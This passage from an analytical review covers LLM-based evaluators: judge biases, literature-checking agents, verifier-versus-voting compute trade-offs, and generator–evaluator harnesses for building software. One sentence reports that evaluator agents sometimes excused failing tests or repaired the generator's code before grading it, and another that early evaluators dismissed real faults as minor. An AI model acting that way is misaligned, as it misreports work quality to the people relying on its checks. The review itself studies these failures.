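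Finally, three judges (GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5.5) read each pair of conjectures with the confirmed objections and chose the one that would contribute more. Each judge saw every pair twice, in opposite orders, and the researchers counted a preference only if the choice stayed the same. In 90 judgements over 30 starting papers, the judges preferred the graph agent's conjecture 50 times and the other 29 times, with 11 ties. This result is significant if the judgements are treated as independent (*p* = 0.02), but they are not independent, because three judges read each pair. When each paper is counted once, the result could be due to chance (*p* = 0.13).

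Scoring significance and plausibility separately shows a trade-off between them. Judges found the graph agent's conjectures more significant by 103 choices to 54, but less plausible by 84 to 39. One starting paper concerned Wythoff Nim, a game in which players take tokens from two piles. It proved that changing finitely many positions from winning to losing, or the reverse, eventually just shifts the pattern of losing positions. The unconstrained agent proposed a refinement for changes that form a rectangle. The graph agent proposed a similar law for all finite changes in a family of related games. The judges preferred this broader conjecture, which would teach more if true but could fail in more cases.

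A mathematician who had written 12 of the starting papers compared those pairs without knowing which agent had produced which conjecture. The mathematician preferred the graph agent's conjecture on eight papers and agreed with the majority of the judges on nine. Given how often each side chose the graph agent, they would have agreed on about 53% of papers by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds that level:

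κ = (0.75 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.47

Kambhamettu and colleagues call this agreement moderate, but with only 12 papers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 91%, a range that includes chance agreement. Nobody has proved any of the conjectures.

### Checking claims against the literature

Some research claims are about what published studies have already found, so an evaluator can check them against those studies. Eze (2026) built VerifyAgent to do this in *Beyond Self-Critique*. It retrieves papers on a hypothesis, breaks the hypothesis into claims and labels each one supported, contested, refuted or unknown. A claim can be labeled supported only if it comes with a verbatim 120-character snippet from a paper's abstract.

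An Advocate then looks for evidence for the claims, a Skeptic looks for caveats and contrary results, and an Arbitrator updates the labels. All three roles use the same model, DeepSeek-R1-32B, though the Advocate and the Skeptic work in separate contexts. The loop stops when fewer than 10% of the claims change their label or shift noticeably in confidence. The snippets are then audited using a small model trained to recognise whether one text implies another and a measure of similarity between snippet and claim.

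Eze tested VerifyAgent on 40 hypotheses about language models. It labelled 22.0% of claims contested, compared with 15.4% for a debate whose roles had identical prompts. A single critic reached 20.1%, so most of that increase can be achieved without debate. The rate of unsupported evidence was 21.7% for VerifyAgent and 25.9% for the single critic, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.61). The Advocate and the Skeptic also made similar claims. Their average similarity was 0.852, just above the 0.85 threshold at which the system judges that the two roles have collapsed into one.

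The stopping rule saved computation, but 77.5% of runs ended with more than 30% of their claims unresolved. Always running three rounds was no better, at 85%. One reason is that the system asks a researcher to clarify doubtful points, and in the tests the reply was always that there was no more context. Rewording can also make the results look stable, because the rule compares only claims whose wording is identical. If the model rephrased every claim and reversed every label, the measured change would be zero.

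Eze did not compare the final labels with experts' verdicts, so the experiment can't show whether VerifyAgent is more accurate than a single critic. Labelling more claims as contested is an improvement only if they really are contested.

### Biases of language-model judges

When no answer key exists, a judge's biases can decide the outcome. The easiest to measure is a preference for a candidate because of its position, first or second. Gottweis and colleagues tested for this by having each version of Gemini judge pairs of ideas in both orders, with 2,000 matches per version. With a simple prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the second idea. Asking it to simulate a debate first almost removed the bias. The debate prompt did not make Gemini 2.0 more accurate on ordinary pairs, but it did help the model choose between two highly rated ideas.

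Newer judges still sometimes choose differently when the options are presented in a different order. In the main experiment by Kambhamettu and colleagues, 12% of choices flipped. In a smaller experiment, where the two agents had the same theorems and differed only in whether the graph linked those theorems, 8 of 18 choices flipped. Some of these flips may be random.

Showing each pair in both orders is a good remedy for position bias. *EvoScientist* (2026), which presents a system for automated research, also uses it. A judge that always picks the second candidate then produces only ties, which are uninformative but favour neither candidate. Swapping the order does not correct for a judge's preferences about length or tone, or for a model's preference for its own text, because these features of the answers are the same in both orders.

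Yu reports that judges tend to favour long answers and familiar styles, and that a GPT-4 judge gave a high ranking to a persuasively written answer with no real content. Confidence can have a similar effect, as in the debate experiment where a judge often chose a false answer that an agent had argued with emotion. An agreeable tone could plausibly work the same way. These effects are harder to isolate than the effect of order, because a longer answer may contain more. To measure them, a researcher has to change the length or the tone while keeping the content the same.

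Removing the difference before judging is often simpler. Kambhamettu and colleagues limited every conjecture to 300 words in a fixed format. Written criteria also help, because they direct the judge to particular qualities and make its reasons easier to inspect. But a judge can still favor impressive prose when scoring a criterion such as "insight". The conjecture referee's criteria are stronger because most of them require evidence that someone else can check.

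The third remedy is to calibrate the judge against human scores. Experts score a sample of candidates, and the designer adjusts the judge's scores to match. If experts give an average of 6 to ideas that the judge scores 8, an 8 should count as a 6. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but it leaves the order of the candidates unchanged, so best-of-N would still choose the same idea. To correct a preference for longer candidates, the adjustment has to include length as a variable. LLM-Rubric, one of the systems Yu reviews, uses a calibration network fitted to individual raters to combine scores on several written criteria.

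### Agreement is not accuracy

Calibration makes a judge agree better with people, which is useful only to the extent that people are right. Yu cites correlations of 0.8 to 0.9 between GPT-4's judgements and average human preferences on two common benchmarks. These correlations are strong evidence that GPT-4 can predict which chatbot answers people like, but they aren't evidence that GPT-4 or anyone else can predict which hypothesis an experiment will support.

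Judges can also agree because they rely on the same information or share a preference. The three judges of conjectures favoured the graph agent 17–9, 17–10 and 16–10, but their verdicts were not fully independent. All three had read the same referees' findings and were told to treat them as established facts. If a referee wrongly reported that a conjecture was already known, all three would probably mark it down. The judges may also share a taste for ambitious claims. If they always chose the more ambitious conjecture, they would agree on every pair but be right only when the more ambitious one was better.

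Human experts can agree for similar reasons. Two groups of oncologists rated 78 of Co-Scientist's proposals for reusing drugs against cancer, and their ratings correlated at 0.75. Both groups gave high marks, partly because another clinician had already removed the implausible proposals. None of the drugs has been tested in the large randomised trials that would show whether it works for its new use.

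A judge's agreement with people means more when those people can check the facts. Yu describes a study of 55 software tasks with explicit requirements, in which a judge that could inspect an agent's work step by step disagreed with the human majority on 0.3% of decisions, compared with 31% for a judge that saw only the final output. Each requirement was either met or not, and the first judge could inspect the work to find out. A scientific hypothesis cannot be checked in a comparable way until someone runs the experiment.

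### When testing is the bottleneck

*Conjecture Machines*, an essay based on interviews with ten Google DeepMind researchers and engineers, argues that agents have made ideas easy to produce, while testing them remains slow and expensive. Mathematics and computer science are partial exceptions, because a program can check many of their results. In other fields, an idea that scores well still has to be tested. For example, AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves designs by generating and scoring many versions, can search for a better catalyst, but a chemist still has to make the substance and measure it. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) makes a similar point about biology and medicine, where each test also gives only part of the answer.

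In the leukaemia study, an expert spent less than an hour writing the goal for the drug combinations and about three hours choosing candidates from the results. Even the preliminary test then required exposing each plate of cells to the drugs for two to four days.

When a laboratory can test only a few ideas, improving the evaluator helps more than generating more ideas. Suppose one idea in 20 would work and the laboratory can test ten. Ten ideas picked at random would yield 0.5 successes on average. If the laboratory instead tests ten ideas accepted by a judge that passes 90% of the good ideas and 30% of the bad ones, the average rises to about 1.4. Generating ten times as many ideas of the same quality doesn't change this figure, because the laboratory still tests ten and the accepted ideas are no better. Halving the judge's false positive rate raises it to 2.4.

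Improving the evaluator is difficult for the same reason. It needs results to learn from, and the laboratory produces them slowly. Published papers are a biased substitute, because a judge that relies on them is exposed mainly to ideas that worked. Gottweis and colleagues list the lack of access to negative results among their system's limitations.

AI agents can produce even theoretical work faster than people can check it. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) had groups of coding agents work on optimisation theory and physical science without giving them any ideas. Within weeks, the agents had produced more than the two researchers could review in months. The researchers found no major error in the part they had checked. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists, in which 46% of those who saved time by using AI spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking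 its output.

Google DeepMind recommends more public money for experimental facilities and automated laboratories. It develops both Co-Scientist and such laboratories, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the bottleneck it describes is real. *L'IA co-chercheuse de Google DeepMind planifie désormais des expériences* (Le Fil IA, August 2026) reported that Co-Scientist could now plan experiments, operate laboratory equipment and write papers. However, automated laboratories suit only some fields, and automated experiments on cells still have to wait for the cells to grow.

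## When is a separate evaluator worth its cost?

Evaluation can take weeks of work in a laboratory, while in a software system it uses tokens that could instead go to more candidates or a stronger generator. Few of the experiments described so far show which use of tokens is best, because the system with the evaluator usually also got more computation. The AI co-mathematician, for example, could work for 48 hours on a problem that its base model had to solve within a token limit.

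### Voting or checking on the same budget

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, gave both methods equal computation. They compared majority voting, which also did well against debate, with a verifier that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Its verdicts vary from run to run, so the system checks each solution several times, averages the results and returns the solution with the highest average. With *S* solutions and *V* checks of each, the cost, measured in solutions, is:

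cost = *S*(1 + λ*V*)

Here λ is the length of a check divided by the length of a solution. The trained verifiers could write twice as much as the generator, so λ was 2. Four solutions with 32 checks each take as much compute as 260 solutions without checks.

Earlier studies had compared the methods with the same number of solutions. By that measure a trained Llama-3.1-8B verifier looks efficient, since it matches voting with a quarter as many solutions. Once the checks are part of the bill, it needs eight times as much computation as voting to reach the same accuracy. In every row of the table, the verifier is the generator itself or a further-trained copy of it:

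| Model | Problems | Computation needed to match voting | Gain over voting's best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained verifier | MATH | 8 times | 3.8%, for 128 times the computation |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained verifier | MATH | 64 times | 5.4%, for 512 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted only | MATH | 4 times | 1.7%, for 64 times |
| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, prompted only | AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5%, for 16 times |
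| Llama-3.1-8B, verifier trained on MATH | AIME 2024 | 16 times | Almost double, for 256 times |

Voting stops improving on MATH after about 128 solutions, so a verifier is worth adding only when there is enough compute to go past that point. The verifier helped most on hard problems, where the right answer is often in the minority, and on the hardest level of MATH it beat voting by up to 30% in relative terms. Elsewhere the gains are small. The MATH tests used 128 problems, so a difference of 1.7% is about two problems.

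Singhi and colleagues also found that the best number of solutions grew in proportion to the compute budget raised to the power 0.57, and the best number of checks per solution in proportion to the budget raised to the power 0.39. With ten times the budget, a system would therefore do best to generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each one about 2.5 times as often.

Iyengar tested an adapted version of this rule on MATH-500, where it was almost optimal, and on GPQA, where it fell 1.2 points short of the best division of the budget. Always using one judge call fell short by 0.1 points on MATH-500 and 2.6 on GPQA, while always using nine fell short by 1.7 and 3.8. The two benchmarks differ because repeated calls help only if they correct one another's mistakes. On MATH-500, taking the majority of nine calls raised the true positive rate from 93.1% to 95.5% and the false positive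 rate from 50.7% to 53.4%, so the ratio between them got slightly worse. On GPQA, the false positive rate fell by a quarter. A designer can tell which case applies from a small set of marked answers.

*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) is a newer comparison that also let both methods decline to answer. It tested a system that rewrites an answer as separate steps, has language models judge each step, and then certifies the answer or declines. On 100 GPQA questions, the system's first answers were right 56.3% of the time and its certified ones 87.6%, but it certified only 35% of attempts. It generated about 45,000 tokens per question, enough for eight ordinary answers. When Gupta and colleagues instead generated eight answers and kept only the questions on which enough of them agreed, they also kept 35%, and 82.9% of those were right. The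 4.8-point difference could easily be chance, since its 95% interval runs from −8.2 to 18.5.

That comparison counts only the tokens the models write. If the tokens the judges read are included, the verifier uses as many tokens as generating 19 answers. A vote among 30 answers, which uses about 1.6 times the verifier's total, kept 41% of the questions and got 92.7% of those right. The verifier also used some tokens without verifying anything. In a diagnostic run, 52 of 88 completed cases ended before any judge had seen the argument, because the system failed to put it into the required form.

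### Strong generator or strong verifier?

For a similar amount of compute, one answer from a stronger generator can be more accurate than a vote among several answers from a weaker one. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) measures compute as the number of answers times the number of parameters in billions. Four answers from a 7-billion-parameter model used 28 units, and a majority vote among them was right 57.5% of the time. One answer from a 32-billion-parameter model used 32 units and was right 65.3% of the time. The small model needed 16 answers, or 112 units, to reach about the same accuracy. On hard problems, no vote among the small model's answers did as well as a single answer from the large model.

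Another option is to let a cheap model write the answers and a strong one check them. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied when this works. They had 14 open models and GPT-4o answer 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logic, and judge one another's answers.

Problem difficulty mainly affected the true positive rate. Verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so on hard problems they reject right answers that differ from their own wrong ones. In one case, GPT-4o calculated a probability of 1/5 and rejected the correct answer, 1/3. In a larger sample of hard problems, 39% of its wrongful rejections contained this kind of mistake.

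The generator's strength mainly affected the false positive rate. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong math answers from the weak Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Weak models often make errors that are easy to see. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had to find the probability that two numbers drawn from the first six primes have an even sum. It correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, then counted that case as even and concluded that the probability was 100%.

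Better solvers were generally better verifiers, as in Lu and colleagues' study. On problems of medium difficulty, the relation was nearly linear. On hard mathematics, verification accuracy levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B were about equally useful as verifiers on the easiest and hardest problems, and with strong generators, mainly because neither helped much in those cases.

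A strong verifier therefore adds most to a fairly weak generator. On 181 mathematics problems that the models solved 70 to 80% of the time on average, GPT-4o's checks narrowed the gap between two Gemma2 models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, from 10.3 points to 2.5. On the same problems, Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o as a generator with GPT-4o as a verifier:

| System | Right answers | Tokens GPT-4o wrote | Tokens Qwen3-4B wrote |
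|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B alone | 93.8% | 0 | 551 |
| GPT-4o alone | 95.2% | 483 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B, checked by GPT-4o | 95.4% | 193 | 551 |

One paper concludes that using GPT-4o as the verifier cuts its token use, and so its cost, by a factor of 2.5. But this counts only the tokens GPT-4o writes. It must also read the solution it checks, which adds roughly 551 tokens. If a provider charges a quarter as much for reading a token as for writing one, the verifier costs as much as writing about 331 tokens, and the saving shrinks from 60% to 31%. There may be no saving in computation, since a model does about as much arithmetic to read a token as to write one.

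The count also leaves out any repeated attempts and Qwen3-4B's own 551 tokens, which take little compute but still some. The 95.4% is the accuracy of the accepted answers among 64 per problem, while a single check apparently uses 193 tokens. Checking all 64 would take about 12,400 tokens. A system that stops at the first accepted answer would need far fewer on these problems, because most answers are right, but more on harder ones.

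Qwen3-4B alone was right 93.8% of the time, and adding the verifier raised that by 1.6 points. The comparison doesn't include a majority vote among Qwen3-4B's own answers, which would use no GPT-4o tokens.

### An application builder with its own tester

Majority voting doesn't work for whole applications, so developers who give a model a long software task must either trust the generator or evaluate its work. In March 2026, Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic described the company's application builder in *Harness design for long-running application development*. A harness is the software that runs a model as an agent and supplies its instructions and tools.

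The work began with web design. A generator wrote a page, and an evaluator opened it in a live browser, used it, took screenshots and scored it on four criteria:

- design quality, meaning that colours, type and layout form a coherent whole;
- originality, meaning deliberate choices instead of templates;
- craft, which covers spacing, contrast and similar basics;
- functionality, meaning that users can find and do what they came for.

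Rajasekaran gave the first two more weight because Claude already did well on the others, and gave the evaluator examples with detailed scores to bring its judgement closer to a person's. The generator then revised the page after each critique, for 5 to 15 rounds and up to four hours. For a Dutch art museum, nine rounds led to a polished but conventional page. In the tenth, the generator replaced it with a three-dimensional gallery that visitors walk through.

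Some of the improvement came from the criteria alone. The generator had them too, and even its first drafts were better than pages made without them. A phrase in the criteria about "museum quality" designs also made the pages look more alike. Scores generally rose over the rounds before levelling off, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last one.

For whole applications, the system had three agents and worked like this:

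1. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a specification. It avoids technical detail, because a mistake there would spread to everything built on it.
2. Before each stage, the generator proposes what it will build and how to test it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two revise it until they agree on what "done" means.
3. The generator builds that stage.
4. The evaluator uses the running application as a customer would, and also checks its server functions and database. If any score falls below a fixed threshold, the stage fails and the generator gets a list of faults.

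Rajasekaran asked a single agent and the full system, both running on Claude Opus 4.5, to build a program for making retro video games. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9. The full system took six hours and cost $200, over 20 times as much. In the single agent's version, the characters didn't respond to the controls. The full system's version was playable, although a wall blocked the way through one level. The full system's planner had asked for 16 features in ten stages, and one stage had 27 agreed criteria. The evaluator's reports were specific enough to act on. For example, it reported that a tool for filling a rectangle placed tiles only where the user started and stopped dragging.

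Early versions of this evaluator dismissed real faults as minor and tended to skip unusual cases. Rajasekaran read their logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and changed the prompt accordingly. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that evaluators running on Qwen-Plus sometimes excused failing tests or repaired the generator's code before grading it. Moderately detailed rules helped them, but very detailed ones made their judgements worse. This tuning takes an engineer's time, which the $200 doesn't include.

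### What the evaluator added to the bill

When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Rajasekaran simplified the system. The generator no longer worked in stages, and the evaluator tested only complete builds. The new version produced a music studio that runs in a browser, in just under four hours:

| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5 minutes | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 hours 7 minutes | $71.08 |
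| Three evaluations | 25 minutes | $10.39 |
| Two rounds of repairs | 1 hour 13 minutes | $42.77 |
| Total | 3 hours 50 minutes | $124.70 |

The evaluator added $53 to a run that would otherwise have cost $72. The evaluations themselves were only 8% of the total cost, and the rest of the added cost came from the repairs they led to. The evaluator found serious gaps in a program that looked finished. For example, users couldn't move clips along the timeline, and the record button didn't record anything.

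These are single runs, and the person who judged them had also designed the system. In the game comparison, the full system had a planner, separate stages, agreed criteria and an evaluator, while the single agent had none of these. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that in such a comparison, the combined effect is credited to whichever feature appears in the label. The budgets were also unequal. For $200, Rajasekaran could have run the single agent 22 times and kept the best result, or let it work for much longer. The model and the task also changed between the two versions of the system.

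Rajasekaran had the same problem when a first attempt at simplifying cut many parts at once, which made it hard to tell which ones had mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better, and Rajasekaran kept the planner and evaluator because both still seemed clearly useful. The account gives no measurements for these removals.

### A boundary that moves

Rajasekaran concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost only when the generator can't do the task reliably alone. The applications were at the edge of Opus 4.5's ability, and the evaluator found significant faults throughout. Opus 4.6 could handle more of the work alone, which made the evaluator an unnecessary expense for those parts, though it still helped with the hardest parts. This is consistent with the arithmetic of verifier gain, which falls to zero as the generator's accuracy approaches 100%, and with the finding that reasoning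 models gain little from verifying their own answers.

The boundary also depends on what a failure costs. Suppose the generator's work is sound with probability *p*. The evaluator catches a share *d* of faulty work and wrongly rejects a share *f* of sound work. A first check costs *k*, repairs and further checks cost *m*, and delivering faulty work costs *L*. If repairs always succeed, the evaluator pays for itself when:

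(1 − *p*)*d*(*L* − *m*) > *k* + *pfm*

In the music run, the first check cost about $3 and everything after it about $50. If we assume *d* is 0.7, *f* is 0.1 and a faulty program costs its user $100, the evaluator is worth its cost as long as the generator succeeds less than 80% of the time. If a faulty program costs $1,000, that threshold rises to almost 99%. A better model can therefore make an evaluator unnecessary for a prototype but not for a payroll system, where faults cost more.

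The cost of a check also varies. *HALLMARK* (2026) finds that language models cost about 100 times as much as rule-based tools for detecting invented citations. Letting the models look things up over several steps costs another two to five times as much, without a proportional gain.

The best controlled evidence on recent models comes from Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarness*. They used five benchmarks of long tasks, such as writing legal memos and building spreadsheets, and made ten attempts at each task. Every method then worked from the same ten attempts, with the generator's own model as evaluator. In their system, one agent checks the claims on which the attempts differ against the source files, and another looks for errors in the claims they share. The average scores were:

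| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Judge that reads the attempts | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| Agent that can also inspect the source files | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, choosing an attempt | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness, choosing and revising | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Perfect choice among the ten | 62.7 | 63.1 |

Nine more attempts and a vote added less than a point, and a judge that only read the attempts added at most one. Checking claims against evidence added about four points, and revision added another two. So newer models can still gain from evaluation on hard tasks, even when they evaluate themselves, but the gain depends heavily on the kind of evaluation. All the methods had the same number of attempts, but their checking costs differed, so the table doesn't show which method gains the most per dollar.

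Zhang and colleagues also found that on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in banking, law and consulting, choosing among Claude Opus 4.8's ten attempts gained 0.6 points where all ten gave the same answer and 6.1 points where they didn't. This resembles Rajasekaran's boundary, but a model can be consistent without being reliable, and 34% of the claims that all ten attempts shared were wrong. Choosing among the attempts can't fix an error they all contain. Revision can, but the evaluator has to find the error first. In about 70% of the shared errors it missed, the evaluator had checked a correct intermediate result, and the mistake was in a later step.

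Limited evidence suggests that weaker models need more checking. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) tests the removal of an "exit gate", apparently a check an agent must pass before it can finish. Removing it lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's score on new tasks by 0.077 and reduced the share of tasks on which the model delivered a result from 88% to 73%. For a 9-billion-parameter model, the change was within the noise, but that comparison used the development tasks, on which the smaller model lost nothing either.

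An evaluator's value also depends on what else is in the system. *MACGen* (2026) tested every combination of a planner, a security adviser and a reviewer with GPT-4o, on programs that had to be both correct and secure. Adding the reviewer to the generator alone raised the success rate from 50.4% to 62.2%. When the planner and adviser were already present, adding it raised the rate only from 68.1% to 70.6%. The percentages are consistent with 119 tasks, so the second gain is just three programs. Better initial instructions had apparently prevented many of the faults the reviewer would have found.

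Extra checks can also cost money without improving results. *Vestrum* (2026) lists several that its developers tried and dropped. In one, the agent graded its finished work against each requirement, which fixed two tasks but broke others and cost 1.9 times as much. In another, the agent wrote its own tests before making a change, which cost 1.3 times as much and didn't change the results. One check they kept, on a different benchmark, compares the agent's notes with the original records. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) found a similar contrast. Requiring evidence for answers added 2.8 points on each of two benchmarks, while a module that raised agent calls per software task from 1.1 to 5.7 lowered the score from 73.0 to 71.4.
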